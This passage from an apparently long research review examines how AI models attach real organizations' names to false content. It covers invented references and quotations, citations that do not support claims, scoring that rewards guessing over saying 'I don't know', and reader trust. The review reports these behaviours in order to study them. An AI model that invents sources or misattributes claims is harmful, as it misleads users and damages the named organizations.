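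The second check also caught many errors. About 31% of the answers named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, but only half of these listed the authors correctly. In the rest, the first author was usually right and the co-authors were made up. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited real papers with working identifiers equally often, but Opus got the authors right in 79% of these references and Sonnet in only 29%.

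The models named the right journal more often than the right co-authors. The study's figures imply that about 1,170 answers, or 5% of the total, named a real paper but did not name the right journal. The study did not count how many invented papers were attributed to real journals, so the 55% is an upper limit on how often the models credited a real journal with a nonexistent article.

Three more studies tested models without search. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) asked ten models for references in four fields. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) asked three models for recent papers on intensive care for brain conditions and told them not to make any up. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) had GPT-5.5 suggest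 20 references for each of 1,000 papers, once at low reasoning effort and once at high. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much computation a model spends on a problem before answering.

| Study | Models | Sample | Share with no matching work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naser | Ten, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69,557 references | 11% to 57%, depending on the model |
| Seifi and Seyfi | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.3, Grok-4 (March 2026) | 300 references | 8%, 27% and 50% |
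| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models (April and July 2026) | 24,518 answers | 10% to 98%, depending on the model |
| Mobini and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 39,986 references | 12% at low effort, 7% at high effort |

Some of the spread comes from differences in the tasks. Topaz and colleagues wanted one particular missing reference, whereas Mobini and colleagues let GPT-5.5 cite any relevant papers, including famous ones. The matching rules also differed. Mobini and colleagues classed a further 8–9% of references separately as possible matches, and they point out that a paper may exist even if a search doesn't find it. When Naser had a model with web search recheck 75 references classed as hallucinated, eight turned out to be real.

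Small samples are another problem. In Seifi and Seyfi's test, Grok-4 invented none of its ten references on dangerously high pressure in the skull, but nine of its ten on complications after a type of brain haemorrhage. Testing only one of those topics would have given a very wrong estimate of how often the model invents references.

A model's expressions of doubt may not show which references to distrust. Mobini and colleagues studied the reasoning summaries that GPT-5.5 provides. At high effort, the summaries contained more mentions of uncertainty and checking, and more of the references were real. But within each effort setting, the lists with more cautious summaries were no more reliable than the others.

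### Obscure subjects

Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six short literature reviews in June 2025, two on each of three mental disorders. It invented 35 of the 176 references, or 20%. The rate was 6% for depression, which researchers have studied extensively, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which they have studied much less. Six reviews is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

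The rate also appears to depend on the topic and on what the prompt asks for. Mobini and colleagues could verify between 53% and 86% of GPT-5.5's references at low effort, depending on the academic field. All ten models Naser tested invented more references when asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work. (Naser reports rates of 74% and 55%, which are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 42%, so only the direction of the difference is worth relying on.) *New sources of inaccuracy?* mentions a study in which ChatGPT invented 0.6% of references on scientific topics with a broad consensus.

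A model's average fabrication rate can therefore mislead individual organizations. A journal that covers a rare disease may find its name on invented articles far more often than the average suggests.

### What search changes

Searching the web greatly reduces the number of references that chatbots invent. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that medical librarians made in August and September 2024, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search tool. ChatGPT invented 70% of its references, compared with 3% for Perplexity, which is built around search. These results no longer describe current tools. In a more recent test on surgical information, *Trust, truth and transparency* found no invented references from five of nine AI tools, including ChatGPT-5 in its "Think" mode and both versions of Perplexity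 tested, while Grok 3 invented 34% of its references. Some of the invented web addresses in that study appeared to belong to the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group.

Searching for longer doesn't necessarily stop models from inventing references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* classed a web address as invented if it was dead and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had never saved a copy. By this measure, two deep research tools invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for eight ordinary models with search. The higher rate came mostly from Google's tool, which invented 13.3%, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. The measure can count a real page as invented if the page has since gone offline and the archive never saved it.

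Search helps less with bibliographic details. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 real papers. With search switched on, the models were given each paper's title and authors and asked for the full bibliographic entry. Only 51% of the entries were entirely correct. Accuracy still varied with a paper's fame and age: the models got 93% of details right for famous papers, 82% for rarely cited ones and 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026.

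Most of these errors were omissions, which don't attribute anything to anyone. The model made the error that matters most to a journal, crediting a paper to the wrong publication, in only 94 of 2,793 entries (3.4%). Typically, it named *Physical Review A* instead of its sister journal *Physical Review Letters*, or credited a preprint server with a paper that a conference had published.

Citations most often fail because the cited page doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* tested 14 models as deep research tools. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. More searching made this worse. The pages GPT-5.4 cited supported 79% of its claims when it was limited to two tool uses, but only 17% when the limit was 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80% to 58%.

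These figures probably exaggerate the rate of false attribution. Another language model graded the claims and marked uncertain ones as failures. The software also applied a link at the end of a passage to every unlinked sentence before it, so it may have counted sentences that the link was not meant to support. Other tests have also found high rates, however. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations about court cases, medical guidelines, research and programming, and required a citation for each factual claim. The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%.

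Training models to search may also lead them to invent more references. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, all without internet access. The newer versions cited far more, so the number of invented references per answer rose in all four pairs of models, even where the share of references that were invented did not. The study conjectures that developers had rewarded the newer models for citing pages found by search, and that the models kept citing when they had no search tool. At least some newer models can therefore invent references even when users don't ask for any, although none of Naser's ten models gave a formal reference in 3,030 answers when the question didn't ask for one.

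### Records that no archive holds

It is harder for an archive than for a journal to show that a reference is invented. A journal can check its list of articles, but many archival documents exist in only one copy, and catalogues are often incomplete. *Important notice*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warns that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even entire platforms. It adds that a failed search does not mean that the ICRC is withholding something. The Guardian and Norway's NRK also worried that people would think they were withholding articles that could not be found, but this suspicion is more serious for an aid organization whose archives cover wars and prisoners.

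The notice's warning that AI tools "always produce an answer" is still sensible, because most of the models that Topaz and colleagues tested almost never declined. But it is no longer true of every model, since Claude Opus 4.8 did refuse some requests.

Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, reported in December 2025 that people had looked for a "Journal of International Relief", which doesn't exist. A chatbot that invents this journal falsely names a real organization only if it says that the International Committee of the Red Cross publishes or holds it. The Library of Virginia told Vergano that ChatGPT had written an estimated 15% of its emailed reference questions, and that some of these cited nonexistent works or documents. The library did not say what share of questions asked for imaginary records. Checking them takes staff time, and the library planned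 to limit how long staff spend on verification.

### Invented staff at the Electronic Frontier Foundation

Websites also publish quotations that institutions never gave. In September 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group that journalists often ask for comment, described false quotations on four websites. One of them, WinBuzzer, quoted EFF's Corynne McSherry in a story about a lawsuit against Microsoft and linked to an article that she never wrote. The journalist reused the quotation in two more stories. Another site, WebProNews, cited an article in *The Verge* for a statement by McSherry, but the article does not seem to exist. The Arabian Post quoted a "Linh Nguyen" from EFF, whom nobody at EFF could remember.

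In June 2026 EFF reported that a site called News-USA Today, which is unrelated to *USA Today*, had quoted five nonexistent EFF staff members in two months. EFF tried to contact the site and got no reply. The site then published an article quoting "Jared Cohen", a nonexistent EFF executive director.

Only WinBuzzer's editor, Markus Kasanmascheff, admitted that AI was involved. He told EFF that the site used AI tools for research and citations, and that for some reason they made up quotations from EFF in particular. It is reasonable to suspect AI at the other sites too, but people invented quotations long before language models existed. EFF itself acknowledged in 2025 that "human sloppiness" could be the cause.

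The episodes also don't give a rate, because EFF reported the false quotations it noticed and nobody counted the genuine ones. To estimate a rate, a researcher could take a random sample of articles that quote EFF and ask EFF to confirm each quotation. EFF could quickly identify any quotations attributed to invented staff. To measure a model's error rate rather than a website's, the researcher would need the model's unedited output.

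### Who let it into print?

When a false quotation appears on a website, a model (or a person) has made it up and someone has published it without checking. WinBuzzer could easily have caught its false quotation before publishing, because the link was dead. Kasanmascheff accepted that every citation needed double-checking and admitted not doing this well enough.

Lawyers have cited invented court decisions since at least 2023, when a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief containing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The problem was still common enough in 2026 for the news agency AFP to report on it in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, published by Digital Journal. In May 2026, Techdirt reported that South Africa had withdrawn a national AI policy because it contained fake citations.

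*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of invented references in scientific papers, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references match no database entry for innocent reasons such as typing errors, so the researchers measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before language models became popular, and attributed the excess to AI. They estimated that four large collections of papers would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025. Their data ended in August, so this figure assumes that the trend continued to December.

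In August 2025 the excess was between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three of the collections, and 1.9% in SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. These shares are far below the rates in tests of models, but the two aren't directly comparable, because most references in a paper don't come from a model and careful authors delete invented ones. Models could therefore still invent references often even if few appear in papers, and a fall in the share that appear could be due to better models or just better checking.

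Zhao and colleagues also estimated that 79% of invented references submitted to a large preprint server got past its moderators, who do not routinely check reference lists. When biology preprints were later published in journals, 85% of their invented references remained. A journal can therefore help spread false attributions as well as be harmed by them.

The number of invented references in print remains uncertain. According to *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, an earlier audit by Topaz and colleagues found just over 4,000 in biomedical papers published over more than three years. Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 in one biomedical collection in a single month. Different methods probably explain much of the gap. Topaz and colleagues flagged individual references, typically those with a nonexistent title and an identifier that led to an unrelated paper, so they would have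 missed many other invented references. Zhao and colleagues counted any rise in unmatched references, which could include some that AI did not cause.

### Invented endorsements, certifications and partnerships

None of these studies counted false claims that an organization had recommended, certified, rewarded or partnered with something. Perplexity made up reviews and attributed them to named doctors, according to a footnote in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. The *New York Times* alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft that chatbots credited its review site Wirecutter with recommendations it never made. Individual cases like these don't give a reliable rate. The rates for scientific references can't be used instead, because a model has to name a source when asked for a reference but not when asked for a product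 description.

A sound test would need to cover at least two kinds of request. In the first, the model writes sales copy for a fictional product, such as an inflatable armband from a company that doesn't exist. The prompt lists the product's features and doesn't mention endorsements. If the copy then says that a lifesaving charity recommends the armband, the researcher knows the claim is false without asking the charity. In the second, a shopper asks which of several real armbands to buy. This is closer to what people do, but the researcher has to check each claimed award or safety certificate against the named organization's public records. Partnerships are harder to check because companies don't always announce them, so the results would need a separate category for unverifiable claims.

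The researcher would count every statement that a named organization had endorsed the product. "Trusted by leading hospitals" and blanks such as "[insert award here]" would not count because neither names an organization. As with news, the results should give a rate per answer and a rate per endorsement. The test should also include some products with genuine endorsements. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by never mentioning endorsements, even though shoppers benefit from knowing that a product has passed a safety test.

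Some sellers will ask for copy that "sounds credible", and others will ask outright for a quotation from a hospital. A false endorsement in the second case is largely the seller's doing, so the results should report it separately from endorsements that the model added on its own. The company running the chatbot may have given it hidden instructions to promote certain products, which is a reason to test finished shopping assistants as well as the models behind them.

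The test would have to be fairly large, since false endorsements might be rare. If 300 independent answers contained none, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, with 95% confidence. Measuring a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point would take roughly 1,500 answers for each model and type of request. Software could pick out the names of organizations, but a person should check a sample of the answers for endorsements the software missed.

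## Why do models attach real names to false content?

Some false attributions, such as the Guardian articles that ChatGPT invented in 2023, come from how developers train and test models. Others arise only when an assistant searches the web.

### Training keeps the words but loses the source

Every document in the training text changes the same numbers inside the model, and nothing records which document caused which change. If forty websites report that a pool will stay open until September, the model becomes more likely to produce that statement, but it doesn't store a list of the sites. The text may not even include the publisher's name, which often appears only in a logo or web address.

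Ordinary training does not leave a language model with a usable record of its sources. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, described models as "often oblivious to the source(s)" of what they learn. They gave each document an identifier during training and then taught the model to cite the identifiers, which worked on artificial data. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) tried a similar method on Qwen models, in one version adding 1.47 billion tokens of text to link facts to documents. Most researchers avoid the problem by having the system cite outside documents. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) counted 126 studies that did this and only 25 that relied on what the model had learned in training.

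In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models thousands of quotations and asked who wrote or said each one. Without outside documents, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet named the right person only about a quarter of the time, and all the models did better with more famous authors. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, which may have lowered the scores. But few sentences from a newspaper circulate as widely as a published quotation, so models may be even worse at remembering which paper printed something.

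Tracing an answer back to its source from the outside is also hard. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine open models on 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, then asked them questions based on those articles. The best of eleven standard search methods put a correct article in its top ten 37% of the time, and the researchers' own method did so 52% of the time. They had disguised most of the questions, so ordinary questions would be easier to trace.

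Training does capture which words tend to follow which. Suppose "according to the" appears 1,000 times in training text about swimming pools, followed by "*Guardian*" 50 times and "*Harwick Courier*" once. A model that matched these frequencies would name the *Guardian* 50 times as often as the *Courier*, even for a fact that only the *Courier* had reported. Mentioning Harwick in the question would make the *Courier* more likely, but from a much lower starting point than the more famous paper.

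Models also learn newspapers' reputations. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed an image-reading model the same news articles under different newspaper names and asked whether each came from a credible source. The typical odds of "yes" over "no" were about 550 to 1 under the *New York Times*'s name and about 1 to 100 under the *National Enquirer*'s. The study didn't test false attribution, but it shows that a model can learn a lot about a newspaper's standing, which is different from remembering what the newspaper printed.

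### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models would produce falsehoods even if their training text contained none. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into true and false. A model that writes only true statements must give them higher probabilities than false ones, so its probabilities could also be used for sorting. They prove that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at sorting an even mix of true and false statements. If it missorts 10%, at least about 20% of what it writes will be false. The exact result includes two correction terms, which are small when a question has many possible wrong answers and the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

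Sorting true statements from false ones is easy when the facts follow a pattern, as spelling does, but not when they are arbitrary, like birthdays. For arbitrary facts, the share that appear exactly once in the training text sets a minimum error rate. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The date, headline and author of a local news story are similar, because they may appear only once and no rule predicts them exactly. This fits the finding that GPT-4o invented far more references on little-studied mental disorders than on depression.

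This result applies to models that have only been through the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know", so false attributions aren't inevitable. Kalai and colleagues argue that this training hasn't fully worked because of how the field scores models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

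Suppose a test asks which newspaper first reported a story, and the model's best guess, the Guardian, has a 30% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns nothing, so the model should guess. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the level of confidence the test asks for. If p is the chance that the guess is right, the expected score for guessing is then:

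p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. If the test asks for 75% confidence, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Chance that the guess is right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a 3-point penalty | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
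| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank o4-mini higher. If each error lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

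The argument shows that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of any model's behaviour results from that scoring. Developers also choose what to train their models to do, so the benchmarks aren't solely responsible. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, one of those developers. Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests for references in the test by Topaz and colleagues, so developers can evidently train models to decline more often.

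### When a model recognizes the name

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, declines to answer questions. The researchers traced how features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts, affect each other. They found that Claude declines by default. A question activates "can't answer" features, and Claude answers only if "known answer" features, which respond to familiar names, suppress them. Michael Jordan's name activates the "known answer" features, so Claude can say that he played basketball. Claude declines when asked about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, but when the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it said that Batkin played chess.

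The same thing can happen without interference if the model recognizes a name but has little information about it. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write, but declined to name a paper by a less famous researcher. An earlier paper, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), supports this explanation. It found features that distinguish known from unknown names, and showed that changing these features could make a model refuse questions about familiar names or invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

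A model is therefore more likely to have learned something accurate about a famous newspaper, but also more likely to answer when it hasn't. If newspapers' names work like people's, the riskiest question is one about an obscure article in a famous newspaper, such as the Guardian, for which ChatGPT has made up articles. A model might refuse to answer the same question about the *Harwick Courier*. This extrapolates from experiments that mostly used people's names, and Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts.

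Nguyen, Xu and colleagues found a similar conflict in ten open models (*The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, 2026). Before a model produced its first word, they compared its score for the most likely opening of an answer, such as "According to", with its score for the most likely opening of a refusal, such as "Insufficient evidence". On unanswerable questions, the answer opening scored higher 27% of the time on average, from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model.

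The models contained information that could have prevented many of these answers, because the opening words of an answer usually had a smaller lead over those of a refusal when the question was unanswerable. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the parts that favoured answering acted in earlier layers than the parts that favoured refusing, which were often too weak to reverse the result. These models were fairly small, with up to 14 billion internal numbers, so the 27% figure may not apply to the much larger models behind leading assistants.

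### What can go wrong after a search

A search gives the model real documents, but they may not be the right ones. It may return a copy of an article instead of the original, as when ChatGPT credited a *New York Times* story to a site that had plagiarized it. Many systems also split pages into short passages before giving them to the model, and a passage from the middle of a reprinted article may not mention the news agency that wrote it.

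A model can also merge sources. In one sentence, it may combine the *Courier*'s news that the pool is staying open with a rival paper's figure for the pool's losses, and link only to the *Courier*.

Models can also add details from their training that a text doesn't contain. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short texts about fictional people who shared the names of 995 public figures. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to label each person's occupation, age and country using only the text. When the text contradicted the facts about the public figure, all three models followed the text. When the text didn't mention an occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the public figure's occupation 17 percentage points more often than it did for people with made-up names. The researchers report this effect for only one of the three models, so it isn't inevitable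 in current models.

Of the labels that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied from memory, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, but the text supported none of them. Someone checking only whether the labels were true would have missed nearly all of these errors. An assistant that did this with a news story could falsely credit the newspaper with reporting a fact about a charity that is true but doesn't appear in the article. As Kalai and colleagues would predict, the model filled gaps from memory 12.4 points more often when the instructions promised a bonus for every specific label. This incentive was in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how rewards during training affect the model.

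### Citations added after the claim

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish between a page that supports a claim and a page that the model used to produce it. A model can name Berlin as the capital of Germany from training alone. Suppose a search also returns two pages, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other praising its nightlife. A model that picks a citation only by matching the word "Berlin" could cite either page. Some systems are designed to write the answer first and find sources afterwards.

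Only the nightlife citation would be a false attribution, since the other page does say that Berlin is the capital. But the citation for the capital would be right by luck, so it would be poor evidence that the system's other citations were reliable.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used an improved version of a test by Wallat and colleagues to see whether models really use the passages they cite:

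1. The model answers a question from five passages, citing one passage for each sentence.
2. The researchers copy four words from one of those sentences into a passage that the model didn't cite for it, and run the model again.
3. They check whether the citation has moved to the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

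The citation moved for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one in seven citations on the Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful, which slightly overstates the result, because the test measures how often four planted words can move a citation, and ordinary documents don't contain planted words. The test does show that word matching can determine which source a model names.

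Wallat and colleagues reported a figure of up to 57% for a much larger model, but they didn't check how often it would have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan show why this check matters. In one version of their test, they added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage at least once in 79–90% of the new answers, compared with 100% without the added words.

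The researchers also tested three search agents that others had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None was clearly better than the original model at citing the passage it had used, and the test was probably large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. Rewarding correct answers does not discourage wrong citations. All four models were small, and the researchers chose the passages for them, so commercial assistants that run their own searches may behave differently.

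### Opinions that become facts

A model can attribute statements to the wrong source even when it has the right document. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's research tool NotebookLM sets of 10 to 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. Most were news articles and legal documents. The researchers asked five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases, and one researcher checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence.

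The researchers found hallucinations in 12 of the 40 answers. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini but 13% for NotebookLM, which provides citations with its answers. With so few answers, chance could explain the difference. The tools rarely invented people or numbers, but they described documents in ways the text didn't support, such as claiming that an article was "written for a general audience". They also presented opinions as facts, which the researchers call attribution drift. For example, one answer presented a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, as fact.

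Attribution drift can make a newspaper appear to hold an opinion that it only reported. Suppose the *Courier* quotes Councillor Dunn as calling the pool a waste of money. If the assistant drops Dunn's name but keeps the link, the answer becomes "The pool is a waste of money (*Harwick Courier*)", as though this were the paper's own view. Something similar may have happened when Gemini wrote that CBC "emphasizes" a cause of the Los Angeles fires. Only experts interviewed by CBC appeared to have discussed that cause.

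The study doesn't establish why models do this. One plausible reason is that a summary has to leave something out, and "the senator said" is easy to drop because the sentence still makes sense without it.

### Questions that assume a source

Someone who asks "What did the *Times* say about the pool?" assumes that the *Times* said something. The model continues text that already includes the newspaper's name, and "The *Times* reported that" is a more natural reply than one that challenges the assumption. If the name is also familiar enough to suppress the model's tendency to decline, the model may invent a report. Asking "Did the *Times* report on the pool?" makes it easier for the model to answer "no".

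Research on false premises suggests that this is a risk. Suzgun and colleagues added false details to news questions, and GPT-5 accepted most of them, though not all of these details were sources. The EBU's researchers suspected that asking for a broadcaster's material had encouraged false attributions. In a review of earlier studies, Nguyen and colleagues report that even leading models don't reliably decline questions with false premises, and that larger models and longer reasoning don't reliably fix this.

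A good test would separate the effect of the newspaper's name from the difficulty of the question. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) describes FalseCite, a set of 82,000 prompts that would be a useful template. The prompts present false claims with no citation, with a random made-up citation, or with a made-up citation on the same subject. A newspaper version could ask about the same event without naming a newspaper, then with the name of one that covered it, and then with the name of one that didn't. If the model invented more when the prompt named a newspaper that didn't cover the event than when it named none, the name would be the likely reason.

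### Which causes search removes

Search is the most effective remedy for the loss of source information in training. A fetched page usually comes with an address and often a publisher's name, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct them from memory. This helps explain why assistants with search invent far fewer references. A search that finds nothing can also alert users that a question's premise may be wrong, provided the assistant reports the result instead of inventing an answer.

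Models that search still have an incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues' argument applies to them too, because a search sometimes fails to find the answer, and a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" then rewards a guess. Search also introduces new errors, such as crediting a site that copied an article, merging sources and choosing citations by matching words. Attribution drift can happen whenever a model summarizes a document, but an assistant that searches summarizes many more documents.

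Search therefore changes which false attributions are most likely. When a model cites an article that never existed, it has usually generated the citation from memory, sometimes because the question assumed such an article existed. A working link to a page that doesn't support the claim more often results from a mistake in choosing, reading or citing the page.

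## Do readers blame the organization that is named?

About a third of British adults say that a news outlet should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. It is less certain that readers actually think worse of an outlet after a false attribution, because in most of the research people were asked how they would react to an error instead of being shown one.

### The BBC's survey

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,000 people in the UK for the BBC, which published the results in October 2025. The first four figures below are from Ponsford (2025), *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, and the last is from the EBU and BBC.

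| View | Share of UK adults |
|---|---|
| AI providers should ensure that AI responses are accurate | 36% |
| The government or regulators should set and enforce the rules | 31% |
| News providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name, even when AI summarization caused the error | 23% |
| The news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news | 35% |
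| "I would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors" (paraphrased) | 42% |

The share who hold the outlet responsible depends on the wording. With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the gap between 23% and 35%. The 35% agreed with a statement, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements whatever they are about. "AI-generated news" could also mean articles that a newspaper produces with AI, which the newspaper is plainly responsible for.

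The word "responsible" is also ambiguous. Some respondents may think the outlet caused the error, while others may only want it to protect its name, as the BBC did when it complained to Apple in December 2024.

The 42% were predicting their own reactions, and the figure doesn't show how much trust they would lose or for how long. It also concerns errors in summaries, so it may not apply to invented articles. Ipsos' *AI Grows Up* concludes that an error "can dent confidence in the outlet named alongside it". That fairly reflects what people said, but the survey didn't measure any actual loss of confidence.

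### Losing trust and being confused

A reader can blame a newspaper without believing that it wrote the false report. The statement that 23% of respondents chose specified that AI had caused the error, so their answers aren't evidence of confusion about who wrote what. Readers could react in four ways to the invented *Harwick Courier* report about asbestos in the pool:

| | Trusts the *Courier* as much as before | Trusts the *Courier* less |
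|---|---|---|
| **Thinks the *Courier* published the report** | Never learns that the report is false | Learns that there is no asbestos and concludes that the paper got it wrong |
| **Knows the assistant made it up** | Blames only the assistant | Thinks the paper should have kept its name out of an unreliable product |

Readers who never learn that the report is false are probably the largest group, and a survey about trust would not detect any harm to them. The difference between misleading readers and damaging the organization also matters in law, since an American false-endorsement claim depends on likely confusion, while passing off also requires damage to goodwill.

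Readers can be confused about who approved a text as well as who wrote it. Someone may know that Siri wrote a summary and still assume that the BBC checked it. Apple's partnership with the BBC, announced in November 2026, makes that assumption more natural. The BBC survey's published figures don't show how many people make this assumption.

### A trusted name makes an answer more believable

People judge an assistant's answer partly by the outlets it cites. *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for the AOP, an association of online publishers. When people completely trusted the cited source, more than 90% trusted the answer. About 25% did when they neither trusted nor distrusted the source, and about 10% did when they completely distrusted it. The AOP has a stake in this result because it wants AI companies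 to value its members' names, and some people may be more trusting of everything, but the differences are very large.

CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) reports that Northwestern University researchers interviewed 20 people who use AI for news. Participants looked for names such as CNN or the *New York Times* among the citations, often without opening the links. Some called this "a transitive property", meaning that if they could trust CNN, they could trust the AI that cited it.

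*Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) reports an experiment in Spain and the UK in which quotations from experts made people more likely to trust an article, whether or not it was accurate. An invented quotation attributed to a real institution could make a false story more convincing in the same way, but the experiment didn't test whether the institution's reputation suffered.

If readers think an answer is as reliable as the outlet it cites, a bad answer might lead them to conclude that the outlet is unreliable. But they could just as easily keep their opinion of the outlet and lower their opinion of the assistant.

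### What experiments have tested

No published experiment seems to have shown people a false AI summary under a real outlet's name and then measured their trust in that outlet. It is therefore unknown whether a correction or a label would repair any damage. Several experiments have tested related questions.

*It's All Fake News!* (Rasul, Calabrese and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 637 people in which perceiving misinformation in traditional and social media news made people less willing to get news from traditional media, social media or AI. Distrust can evidently spread from one kind of news to another. But the experiment was about whole categories of media, so it doesn't show that an error by ChatGPT would harm the particular newspaper it named.

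A fall in readers' stated trust may not predict what they do. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* reports a field experiment in which randomly chosen readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* saw material on how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Their trust in news, including the *Süddeutsche*, fell by a small amount, 0.1 standard deviations, which is roughly enough to move a typical reader from the 50th percentile to the 46th. Yet their daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards. Five months later, subscriber retention was 1.1% higher, which meant about a third fewer cancellations.

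A plausible explanation is that readers find a newspaper more useful when they worry about fakes elsewhere, even if they trust it slightly less than before. The 42% in the BBC's survey who said they would trust an outlet less might likewise keep reading it. But nobody told the *Süddeutsche*'s readers that the paper itself had published a fake, and readers who believed it had might well have left.

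Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, also studied where people put blame when they can't assign it to a machine. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had caused harm, such as a fake kidnapping call made with a cloned voice. The participants first divided fault between the victim, the AI's user, the company deploying it and the AI system itself. They were then told that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and were asked to divide it again.

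At first, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI. When they had to reassign that fault, they didn't always give all of it to the deploying company. Some went to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers calculated the shift. A newspaper named in a made-up report is also a victim, so some of the blame might shift to it too. However, the victims in the kidnapping case had posted videos that made the voice cloning possible and had failed to verify the call. The *Courier* would have done nothing comparable, and none of the four cases involved a misattributed source.

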